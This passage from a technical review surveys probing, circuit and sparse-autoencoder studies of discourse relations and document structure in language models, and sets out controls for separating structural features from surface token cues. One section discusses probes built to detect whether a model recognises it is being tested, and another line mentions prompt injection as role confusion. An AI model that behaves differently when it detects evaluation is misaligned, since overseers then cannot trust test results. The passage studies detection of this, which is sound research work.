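2. Average the weights between each pair of discourse units, in both directions.
3. Use a standard parsing algorithm to find the tree that best fits these averages.

They built two kinds of tree. One nests units inside larger spans, as RST does. The other attaches each unit directly to another unit, and its obvious baseline is a chain that attaches every unit to its neighbour. The table shows how well the best head matched the trees of human annotators in the RST Discourse Treebank and in GUM, a corpus of 12 genres:

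| Method | Spans, RST treebank | Attachments, RST treebank | Attachments, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| BART encoder | 39.1 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| BERT with random weights | 25.5 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Simple tree (right-branching or chain) | 9.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on the same corpus | 72.0 | 71.2 | 56.7 |

On spans, BERT scores 26 points above the simple tree but only 10 above the untrained network. Since the untrained network has learned nothing from text, the 10-point gain is the better estimate of what BERT learned. On attachments, the chain is the stronger baseline. BERT beats it by about 5 points on newspaper articles and 3.5 on GUM, while BART beats it by 1.3 and 0.1. These margins are small, and they come from the best of BERT's 144 heads and the best of an even larger number in BART, so chance could have contributed.

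The extracted attachments resembled the chain more than any other structure Huber and Carenini compared them with, perhaps only because attention often favours nearby text. The nested trees, which came mostly from higher layers, were less trivial. They resembled the output of trained parsers, but more than 20% of the spans they got right were ones the parser had missed. The heads that produced the best trees were still the best after fine-tuning on other tasks. But neither kind of tree has relation labels, so this method can't show whether a model distinguishes a cause from a contrast.

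### One set of labels for 13 languages

The largest probing study so far is Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*. It covers 23 models and about 224,000 pairs of units in 13 languages. The annotations follow four different theories of discourse, so the researchers first mapped every corpus onto 17 shared classes:

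| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Temporal | temporal |
| Structuring | structuring, such as items in a list |
| Thematic | framing, attribution, mode, reformulation, comparison, elaboration |
| Causal-argumentative | causal, adversative, explanation, evaluation, contingency, enablement |
| Topic management | topic adjustment, topic change, topic comment |

The adversative class includes contrast and concession.

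The probe reads attention weights, on the reasoning that attention is the only route information can take from one statement to another. After the model processes the whole document, the probe takes three numbers from each attention head for each pair of units: the largest weight between tokens within the first unit, the largest within the second, and the largest from the second back to the first. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair has 3,072 numbers. A small neural network predicts the pair's class from them.

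Probes generally scored higher on larger models and on those with more multilingual training. The probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 49.1%, and the best probe, on Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, scored about 58%. For comparison, Eichin and colleagues fine-tuned an older system, DisCoDisCo, on all the corpora together, and it scored 47.9%. When they trained a separate copy for each corpus, DisCoDisCo scored 17.8 points higher, which is well above every probe's score.

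In Aya-23, the probe's accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and settled around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by 5 to 10 points for the Romance and Germanic languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. Eichin and colleagues conclude that discourse representations are most similar across languages in the middle layers. Accuracy could fall this way even if the model kept the information. More than half of the data is English, so the probe would do worse on Turkish if the later layers represented the same relations differently in each language.

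A probe trained only on English still scored 49% on Spanish, 48.2% on Portuguese and 45.3% on French. It can't have done this by recognising the English word "but", though it could have used attention patterns that "but" shares with its Spanish equivalent, "pero". A multilingual model may well have such shared patterns.

The probe did best on adversative and enablement relations, with performance peaking around layers 10 to 20, and did poorly on evaluation and explanation at every layer. It often mistook elaboration, the most common class, for framing or explanation. It also labelled most comparisons as adversative, partly because some of the original corpora don't separate similarities from differences. Some errors therefore reflect differences between annotation schemes that remained under the shared labels.

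### Finding a circuit for a relation

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that is enough to perform a task. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for circuits that handle discourse relations in GPT-2 medium. Their method needs pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers, so they designed a task in which changing the relation changes the right continuation:

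| Opening | Connective | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is hungry | so | he goes to the canteen |
| Bob is hungry | but | the canteen is closed |

The prompt lists both continuations as options. The opening and one continuation come from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o mini wrote the other continuation to fit a new connective. Each of 13 relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank has a standard connective and five alternatives. GPT-2 could follow the instructions only after fine-tuning on separate examples, and was then right only about 80% of the time.

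The researchers treated the model as a graph in which an edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. To find the edges that matter, they gave the model the "but" prompt and asked what would happen if a single edge carried its value from the "so" prompt. Testing every edge separately would be slow, so they used an approximation that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass:

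*effect of an edge ≈ (z_so − z_but) · g*

Here *z* is the output of the earlier component in each run. The gradient *g* measures how sensitive the model's preference for "he goes to the canteen" is to small changes in the later component's input. A large positive effect means the edge pushes the model towards the "so" answer. For each relation, Miao and Kan averaged the effects over a sample of examples and ranked the edges by the size of their average effect.

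They then patched the top edges together and measured faithfulness:

*faithfulness = preference after patching / preference on the real "so" prompt*

Suppose the model's preference for the canteen visit is 5 on the "so" prompt and −4 on the "but" prompt. Faithfulness starts at −4/5, or −80%. If patching some edges raises the preference from −4 to 4.5, faithfulness rises to 4.5/5, or 90%.

Averaged over the 13 relations, about 200 edges, or roughly 0.2% of the model's connections, were enough to reach 90%. Random sets of edges achieved almost nothing at that size and began to help only beyond 1,000 edges. A stricter comparison used the circuit for a different task, in which the model completes "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". This circuit levelled off at about 50%.

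That 50% suggests that much of the effect comes from general mechanisms for picking an item out of the prompt. The results vary by relation. For conjunction ("and") and equivalence ("in other words"), the circuit from the other task did about as well as the discourse circuit or better, so those results are not evidence of anything specific to discourse. The discourse circuits had a clearer advantage for comparisons and causes, although the causal circuits had lower faithfulness than most.

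### What the relations share

Any two of the 13 circuits had 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges in common. The circuit for the sentence about John and Mary shared only about 20 with these circuits, and two random sets of 200 edges would share fewer than one on average. But overlap did not predict how well the circuit for one relation worked on another (the correlation was −0.007).

The overlap may come more from the task's format than from how the model processes discourse. Every prompt has the same layout, with two quoted options, an opening and a connective, so every circuit has to find the options and choose between them. A task with the same layout but no discourse relation, such as choosing the longer option, would be a closer comparison than the sentence about John and Mary.

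Miao and Kan also found circuits for synonyms, antonyms, negation, modality (words such as "might") and coreference (two expressions referring to the same thing). The modality circuit overlapped most with the discourse circuits and the coreference circuit least, although coreference was relatively prominent when the second statement expands on the first. In the lower layers, all the edges in the discourse circuits also appeared in these linguistic circuits. Edges found only in the discourse circuits mostly ran from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20. This is consistent with early layers processing words and middle layers combining statements, but the result depends on a list of only five linguistic features.

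Circuits found with the Penn examples also worked on corpora annotated under other theories, including RST. With 200 edges, they nearly matched circuits found directly on each corpus. They were slowest to transfer to chat messages from players of the board game Catan, where some failures involved interjections such as "yay!!!!!", which are rare in newspapers. Miao and Kan suggest that GPT-2 may have a shared representation of discourse relations. But they took the connectives for every corpus from the same list, so a circuit that only processes those connectives would also transfer.

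### Does the model only read the connective?

In all these results, the probe or circuit may be responding to a word such as "because" or "but" rather than to the relation itself. The two prompts in *Discursive Circuits* differ only in the connective, so every effect must start there. The model still has to work out which continuation fits, which takes more than recognising a word. But the experiment shows only how GPT-2 uses a relation when a connective marks it, not whether it can infer one without a connective.

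Connectives make relations easier to identify. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that connectives often identify a relation unambiguously, and that language models reason better about relations when the connective is present. Eichin and colleagues found that Thai was the only language for which a probe trained on that language alone beat the multilingual probe. They suggest a likely reason is that the annotators of their Thai corpus marked only explicit relations, which are those signalled by a connective.

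Comparing results for explicit and implicit relations would address the objection directly, but the main probing and circuit studies rarely allow it:

| Study | Connective in the input | Results for implicit relations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Where the review has one | Not separate |
| Koto and colleagues, naming relations | Where the text has one | Not separate |
| Koto and colleagues, missing connectives | Removed | Removed connectives only |
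| Eichin and colleagues | Where the text has one, always in Thai | Not separate in the main results |
| Miao and Kan | Always | None |

Explicit relations with their connectives removed differ from typical implicit relations. Writers tend to leave a connective out when readers can easily do without it, as with the pool and the pump. They may include "but" because the contrast would otherwise be hard to see. BERT's 59% on missing connectives could therefore be higher or lower than its score would be on naturally implicit relations. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual test of model performance, covers both explicit and implicit relations, but it has models mark the connective in the explicit task and supply the missing one in the implicit task. A difference between the two scores would partly reflect the different instructions.

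The differences between classes in the multilingual study also fit the objection. Adversative relations, which English often marks with "but" or "although", were among the easiest to classify. Eichin and colleagues say that models struggle with relations that require implicit reasoning, such as explanation. The probe's low score on explanation might mean that the model doesn't represent explanations well, or that fewer of them are marked with "because".

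### When the connective doesn't settle the answer

A newer experiment makes the connective insufficient on its own. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The right word depends on both the connective and the first clause:

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able to pass | unable to pass |
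| She breaks rules | unable to join the team | able to join the team |
| She did not break rules | able to join the team | unable to join the team |

A model that linked "so" with "able" would get the second row wrong. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, although the test set had only 30 hand-checked samples.

The researchers then used patching to find where the decision forms. Swapping the activation at "so" with the one at "yet" changed Llama's answer in the early and early-middle layers, but not later. At the last token of the prompt, swapping had little effect in the lower layers and flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. The information evidently moves from the connective to the end of the prompt between the early-middle layers and layer 15.

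Probes at the connective could also detect whether the first clause was positive or negative, even when "not" reversed its sense. The best attention heads for this were around layer 10. Two heads in layer 3 predicted the final answer almost perfectly from the connective's position, which would be remarkably early for a model to have combined the connective with the clause. The significance of this result depends on the mix of verbs in the probe's training data. If all the verbs were positive, "so" would always go with "able", and a probe could predict the answer from the connective alone.

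Llama also seems to process positive and negative verbs in much the same way. Between 61% and 79% of its 1,000 most important edges were the same for both, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt.

A model could still solve the task with a shortcut. It could judge whether the first clause sounds good or bad, keep that judgement after "so" and reverse it after "yet". This rule solves every sentence in the table without any notion of cause. It would fail on "He slept soundly all night, so he was ___ to describe the burglar", where a pleasant first clause leads to "unable". Bhattacharyya and Wein's sentences don't show whether a model uses this rule or has a notion of cause. They also don't test implicit relations, because the connective is always present.

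### Little evidence from sparse autoencoders

Few studies seem to have looked for sparse autoencoder latents that represent discourse relations, as of 2026. Miao and Kan avoided sparse autoencoders because they wanted to describe processing across the whole model.

It is also unclear whether individual discourse relations have their own directions in the residual stream. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) found a direction for a broader rhetorical habit, explaining by analogy, and described the same test for individual relations as a promising extension. Xu computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that ask for a technical explanation from the average on prompts that ask for an analogy. Adding this direction to Gemma 2 9B raised the quality of its analogies from 2.74 to 3.53 on a five-point scale. Asking for an analogy in the prompt gave a score of 4.38.

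Steering at high strengths made the text collapse. Xu traced this to the word "Imagine", a common way to begin an analogy. About 10% of the direction's length pointed towards that word's output vector, and removing this component fixed the problem. A direction for causes, found by the same method, might contain a similar component for "because".

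## How to tell structural encoding from surface token cues

Xu could correct the analogy direction because one word, "Imagine", caused the problem. But document structure usually comes with several cues at once. A paragraph break tends to come with a newline, a full stop, a short last line and new vocabulary in the next paragraph. A latent that responds to any one of these can look like a feature for paragraphs.

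| What the feature may really follow | Why it looks structural | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary token | Most newlines in the corpus end paragraphs | Token-only baseline, added and deleted newlines |
| Distance from that token | Activation is highest just after a newline, where paragraphs start | Position-only baseline |
| Typical vocabulary | "Participants" and "measured" are common in methods sections | Word-count baseline, passages moved between sections |
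| Labels that the probe has memorised | A flexible probe can learn which words go with which label | Control tasks |

Each control removes one explanation and leaves the others standing, so a convincing case needs several of them.

### Baselines from tokens and positions

A token-only baseline predicts the label from the token and its neighbours, without a language model. Suppose a collection of emails has 1,000 newlines, of which 200 end paragraphs and 800 wrap lines. All 200 paragraph ends follow a full stop, but so do 40 of the wraps, because a line sometimes ends where a sentence does. A baseline that labels every newline after a full stop as a paragraph end, and every other newline as a wrap, would be right for 960 of the 1,000 newlines, or 96%.

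A probe with 97% accuracy hardly improves on the rule that a newline after a full stop ends a paragraph. But in a test set with 40 paragraph ends and 40 line wraps, all after full stops, that rule would be right only half the time. A probe that still scored 97% there would have to use something else. If the tokenizer merges the full stop with the newline, the merged token can also reveal the answer.

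A position-only baseline predicts structure using only the distance from the last newline or from the start of the document. In hard-wrapped text, for example, a newline after four words probably ends a paragraph, since most wrapped lines are longer. For claims about upcoming text, a similar baseline uses the first few real tokens of the paragraph.

Researchers can also control for position by shuffling labels only among examples at the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position. This probe can learn at which positions patching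 tends to succeed, but not which states succeed at a given position. The real probe had a higher AUC in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of paragraph ends could shuffle labels among newlines that are equally far from the previous newline.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a related control to strings of nested brackets, whose hierarchy is somewhat like that of sections and subsections. It gives each string another string's whole label sequence, so the labels keep their usual relation to position but no longer match the brackets. Control probes scored about 24%, the most a probe can score from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

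### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model or from the probe's own training. They trained probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. "Pool" might always be a verb and "the" always a noun. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

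*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task alone, the three probes look equally good. The control task shows that the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

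Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because word identity is easier to read there.

Other researchers have objected to these control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74% on random tags and 94% on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests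 suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe.

The original recipe fails for newlines because it assigns random labels by token. If every example is the same newline token, they all get the same label, and any probe scores 100%. Shuffling labels among newlines at matched positions avoids this problem.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a model encodes document structure. If the model represents "newline after a full stop", a simple probe can read that from the activations, do well on paragraph ends and fail on random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though it was following a surface cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check and takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the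 target property.

### Random models and random autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need a different baseline because they have no labels to shuffle. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Automatically generated descriptions of latents from the random copies, which had learned nothing about language, often scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models.

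Another control replaced each token's starting vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred, and label scores fell almost to chance. Consistent token vectors therefore seem to be enough to make many latents look interpretable. A latent for newlines, for example, needs little more than a newline vector that differs from other tokens' vectors.

To look for differences that the label scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over tokens. If *p_v* is the share of its activation that falls on token *v*, the entropy is

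*H = −Σ p_v log p_v*

A latent active only on newlines has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Entropy rose through the layers in the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random ones, so most latents in the random models were active on one or a few tokens.

Entropy alone can't show whether a latent encodes structure. In a corpus of plain text, a perfect paragraph-end latent might be active only on newlines and so have low entropy. A latent that is active on the five tokens after any newline would have high entropy because it responds to many different words, even though it depends only on the newline. Comparing the trained model with the random copy is more useful. If a search finds as many "paragraph" latents in the random copy as in the trained model, it is probably picking up token cues rather than structure.

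Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder vectors kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine with those starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, such baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard measures:

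| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores don't show that trained latents are meaningless, only that good scores can't establish their meaning.

The same team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real activations are similar, a dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for newlines than one for the start of an appendix.

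### Crossing the cue with the structure

Researchers who write their own test texts can vary surface cues and structure independently. HTML is convenient for this because a newline in the source renders as a space, while a paragraph tag starts a new paragraph.

Take the last sentence about the pool lessons and the first about the bakery. Put either a newline or a space between them, and enclose them either in separate paragraph tags or in separate span tags, which don't affect the layout. Then measure a latent at "The" in "The bakery", so that the measured word is the same in all four versions. These activations are invented:

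| Newline present | Paragraph boundary present | Cue detector | Structure detector | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the newline is the average of the two rows with a newline minus the average of the two without. The effect of the boundary is calculated the same way, using the rows with and without a boundary. The newline and boundary effects are 8 and 0 for the cue detector, 0 and 8 for the structure detector, and 5 and 4 for the mixture.

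Ordinary plain text falls mainly in the top and bottom rows, where the three latents look nearly the same, so the middle rows are needed to tell them apart. The middle rows also help distinguish the mixture from a latent that needs both properties, with activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0. The two have similar effects (4 and 4 for the latent that needs both), but this latent doesn't activate when either property is missing. A latent for newlines at the ends of plain-text paragraphs might behave this way.

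Sun and colleagues tested one of the middle rows by adding newlines inside paragraphs. Testing the other requires real paragraph boundaries without newlines. Even a latent that passes both tests might be responding to the paragraph tag, which is also a surface cue, so the experiment needs repeating with other ways of marking paragraphs.

Researchers can also change the structure while keeping the nearby tokens the same. Suppose two documents end with the same 30 tokens, including a full stop, a newline and the start of another sentence. In the first document, blank lines separate the paragraphs and single newlines wrap the text. In the second, every paragraph is one long line. The same newline falls inside a paragraph in the first document and ends one in the second. A latent whose activation differs between the two must depend on the earlier context. Researchers would still need to match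 the distance from the previous newline, because a long line could also explain the difference.

To test whether a model encodes sections, researchers can separate position from vocabulary by placing the same passage in different sections. For example, a description of laboratory equipment could appear under "Methods" in one version of an article and under "Discussion" in another. To test discourse relations, they can compare pairs of text spans that are linked by a connective with pairs that are not. Most existing studies leave out the pairs without a connective, known as implicit cases.

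### A real two-by-two test

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses this design to examine probes that supposedly detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. Benchmark questions differ from chat requests in format as well as purpose, since they have numbered options and fixed templates, so Devbunova varied the two independently.

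She used activations from Llama 3.1 8B and matched the lengths of the two main sets of prompts. One probe learned from the usual two sets, and another from all four combinations. The table shows how often each called a prompt a test at layer 24:

| Prompt | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test question, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test question, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
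| Ordinary request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detects format almost perfectly. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on it, so it responds more to the template than to the style. Format is a kind of document structure, so the probe may be detecting a structural feature even though it was designed to detect something else.

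Devbunova concludes that the second probe learns the underlying context, but it may instead recognise the quirks of each source, because each combination of context and format came from its own source. All the casual test questions were opening turns from one dialogue dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ordinary requests in benchmark format. Recognising these quirks would produce the same numbers, particularly since the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts. It would be better to test the probe on new sources for each combination. A study of paragraphs has the same problem if all its paragraph boundaries without newlines come from HTML.

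### Other formats and tokenizers

A structural feature should carry over to formats that the researcher did not use to find it. For example, a researcher could train a probe for paragraph starts on plain text, then test it on HTML, LaTeX and indented paragraphs without retraining. The title of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) suggests that a direction found with one kind of prompt may not work for another.

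Changing the tokenizer is harder, because a model's latents depend on the tokens it learned from. Researchers can test the same model on a full stop and newline both as one merged token and as separate tokens, although the less common form may be unfamiliar to it. DeepSeek-V3 is a good candidate, since its developers deliberately split some merged tokens during training. Researchers can also repeat the search in a model with a different tokenizer. Finding a similar latent there would show that one tokenizer's merges don't explain the result.

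A model's representation of a structure doesn't always follow the structure's most official marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that, in chat transcripts, probes for who is speaking generally follow the style of the text rather than the role tags around it.

### When two distances overlap

Researchers who can't edit the text can still adjust their correlations. Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.5 with distance from the last newline and 0.6 with distance from the last full stop. The two distances have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, because paragraphs also start new sentences. The partial correlation estimates what remains of the link with newline distance after adjusting for full-stop distance:

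*r = (r_LN − r_LF · r_NF) / √((1 − r_LF²)(1 − r_NF²))*

Here *L* is the latent, *N* the newline distance and *F* the full-stop distance. With these numbers,

*r = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.08 / 0.57 ≈ 0.14*

So most of the correlation of 0.5 probably comes from sentences. Adjusting the full-stop correlation for newline distance instead gives (0.6 − 0.35) / √(0.75 × 0.51), or about 0.40. The latent is mainly a sentence tracker, even though it first looked almost as good at tracking paragraphs. For Spearman correlations, the same formula works on the ranks.

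Adjusting for length can also strengthen a correlation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured a direction that separates users' text from the assistant's. On a set of requests, the direction's correlation with a communication style score rose from 0.26 to 0.29 after adjustment for length. Length was related to the style score but only weakly to the direction, so removing its influence made the relationship between the direction and the score clearer.

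A partial correlation removes only what the measured variable captures. Distance from the last full stop is a rough measure of position in a sentence, so a latent that tracks only position in the sentence could still correlate slightly with newline distance after adjustment. The 0.14 correlation is small enough to have arisen this way.

### Do "reasoning" features only detect "wait"?

The most developed debate over surface cues is about reasoning rather than document structure. Models trained to reason step by step often write words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" when they reconsider. These words accompany reasoning much as newlines accompany paragraph breaks.

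Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used ten such words to find latents in a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their measure, ReasonScore, is

*score = s_near · H^0.7 − s_elsewhere*

where *s_near* is the latent's share of the average activation of all latents near one of the ten words, and *s_elsewhere* is its share in the rest of the text. "Near" means from two tokens before the word to three after. *H* is an entropy between 0 and 1 that is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words, so the measure penalises latents for a single word. But a latent that detected any word on the list would still score well.

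From the 200 highest-scoring latents, the researchers hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with some of these latents. One raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. On the MATH-500 test, the best latent raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4%, and another made the reasoning 20.5% longer.

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain is four of them. The researchers had also tested all 46 latents on MATH-500 and kept the nine that raised the score most, plus one that shortened the answers. In that trial, 29 had little effect and eight made the model worse. Choosing the best of 46 would produce some apparent gains by chance, at least on MATH-500.

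Their other evidence is harder to attribute to chance. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model and then adapted it to the reasoning model, to reasoning texts or to both. None of the 46 latents appeared after adaptation to the model alone and 4% appeared after adaptation to the texts alone, but 51 to 60% appeared after both. Exposure to "wait" in the texts was therefore not enough. However, the researchers accept that the test could miss a feature whose direction rotated during fine-tuning, because it counts a latent as present only if its direction closely matches. An old detector for "wait" could therefore look new.

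Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to make supposed reasoning latents fail. They ranked latents by how differently they responded to reasoning and to ordinary web text:

*d = (mean on reasoning − mean on web text) / pooled standard deviation*

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the top 100 latents and found the words and phrases that activated each one most. They inserted a few of these into web text and measured the change in activation. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Across the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% became more active by at least 0.8. These shares may be somewhat high, because the researchers classified each latent by the insertion method that affected it most.

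They then examined 248 latents that had passed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation for each, then tried to write text without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. To count as counterexamples, texts without reasoning had to activate the latent above half its maximum on the original samples, and paraphrases had to keep it below 5% of that maximum. By the paper's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

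Ten rounds of searching by a capable model might find counterexamples for almost any latent. Applying the same procedure to latents with a well-established meaning would show how many of them pass. The criteria are also strict enough to reject a latent that combines reasoning with a preference for certain phrases. Ma and colleagues say their results don't exclude such mixtures or a representation spread over many latents.

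The paper also gives a reason why autoencoders would be biased towards cues. Suppose reasoning adds 1 to a direction for "wait" and 0.1 to each of 100 other directions, so that the two parts have the same total size. With one latent for each direction and a penalty of *λ* = 0.4, the best activation for each latent is its original value minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The "wait" latent keeps an activation of 0.8, and the other 100 latents have an activation of zero. Autoencoders may capture newlines more readily than paragraphs for the same reason, because a newline is a compact cue and a change of subject can take many forms.

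The two studies overlap only partly. Ma and colleagues used the same reasoning model, layer and autoencoder as Galichin and colleagues for some of their tests, but they selected latents with *d* instead of ReasonScore. They don't report injection results for the 46 chosen latents. Their steering test used three latents in a different model, Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy fell in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. These results therefore don't refute the gains in the DeepSeek model.

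Better benchmark results from steering wouldn't show whether a latent encodes structure or only a word. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording improved results on these benchmarks. A latent that represents only the word "wait" could also improve results, because a model that writes "wait" more often may spend more tokens checking its answer. One way to test this is to raise the probability of "wait" directly until it appears as often as it does under steering. If steering with the latent still worked better, the latent's effect would have to involve more than that word.

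For now, Ma and colleagues have the stronger case about latents chosen by contrast alone. No one has yet tested the 46 latents from the DeepSeek model with the most relevant method. Galichin also co-wrote the study of random autoencoders, so researchers on both sides of this dispute have found that it is too easy to score well on the usual metrics.

### Testing whether the model uses the feature

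The baselines can't show whether the model uses a feature, so researchers test that with ablation and patching. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe on the ablated activations can show whether a copy of the information survives in other directions.

A feature can also matter without promoting any particular token. Liu and Deng multiply a latent's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the attention heads in the next layer. The query result shows how the latent changes what the current token attends to, and the key result shows how it changes how much later tokens attend to the current one. A paragraph-start latent with a large key result could help attention heads locate the start of the paragraph from later tokens. This calculation uses only the weights, so confirming the effect still requires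 an intervention on real text.

### How much cue dependence is acceptable?

A definition of structural encoding can't require a feature to be independent of every surface cue, because the tokens are a model's only evidence of structure. If a document marks its paragraphs only with newlines, even a perfect paragraph feature has to depend on them. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a line's length across many widths, but a misplaced `@@` can disrupt it.

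A reasonable test for structural encoding is whether several cues feed one representation that later computation uses. A blank line, an indent and a paragraph tag should move the activations in the same direction, and the model should respond to that direction in the same way whichever cue produced it. A model with a separate, unrelated detector for each cue would fail this test, even if each detector was accurate.

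A single latent could still respond to a fixed list of markers learned in training, but two further tests help to exclude this. First, the latent should stay inactive when context cancels a cue, as with a newline in hard-wrapped text. Second, it should respond to a new marker once the document has established it, which a fixed list could not do. For example, if the first ten paragraphs of a text end in "%%", a paragraph latent should respond to the eleventh "%%", even though it doesn't respond to "%%" in other documents.

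Patching can then test whether the model uses the shared representation. A researcher could take an activation after a paragraph tag, extract its component along the shared direction, and patch that component into a plain-text document at a newline that only wraps a line. If the model then starts the next sentence as it would start a new paragraph, information from the tag has had the effect that a plain-text paragraph break normally has.

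### A procedure for testing a structural feature

1. Define the structure and list the cues that usually accompany it. Check how the tokenizer divides the boundary, and choose a token to measure that is the same in every condition.
2. Search for candidate latents or train a probe on one set of documents. Use different documents for every later test.
3. Calculate what tokens, positions and word counts can predict without the model. Report the feature's score separately on examples where these baselines fail.
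4. For a probe, train a control on labels shuffled among examples at the same position. For a latent, repeat the search in a copy of the model with random weights.
5. Cross the main cue with the structure in a two-by-two design, using many texts from more than one source. Report both effects and whether the feature needs both properties together.
6. Keep the tokens around the boundary fixed and change the structure through the earlier context. If editing is impossible, use partial correlations and treat small remainders with caution.
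7. Test the feature, without retraining, on other formats and on a marker that only the current document defines.
8. Patch the feature from one format into another, and measure an effect beyond the boundary token. Compare it with a patch of equal size along a direction for the cue alone.
9. Ablate the feature. If nothing changes, train a new probe to see whether the information survives elsewhere before concluding that the model doesn't use it.
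10. Name the feature after the tests it passed. If it separates paragraph ends from line wraps in plain text but fails on HTML, "paragraph-ending newline" is a more accurate label than "paragraph boundary".
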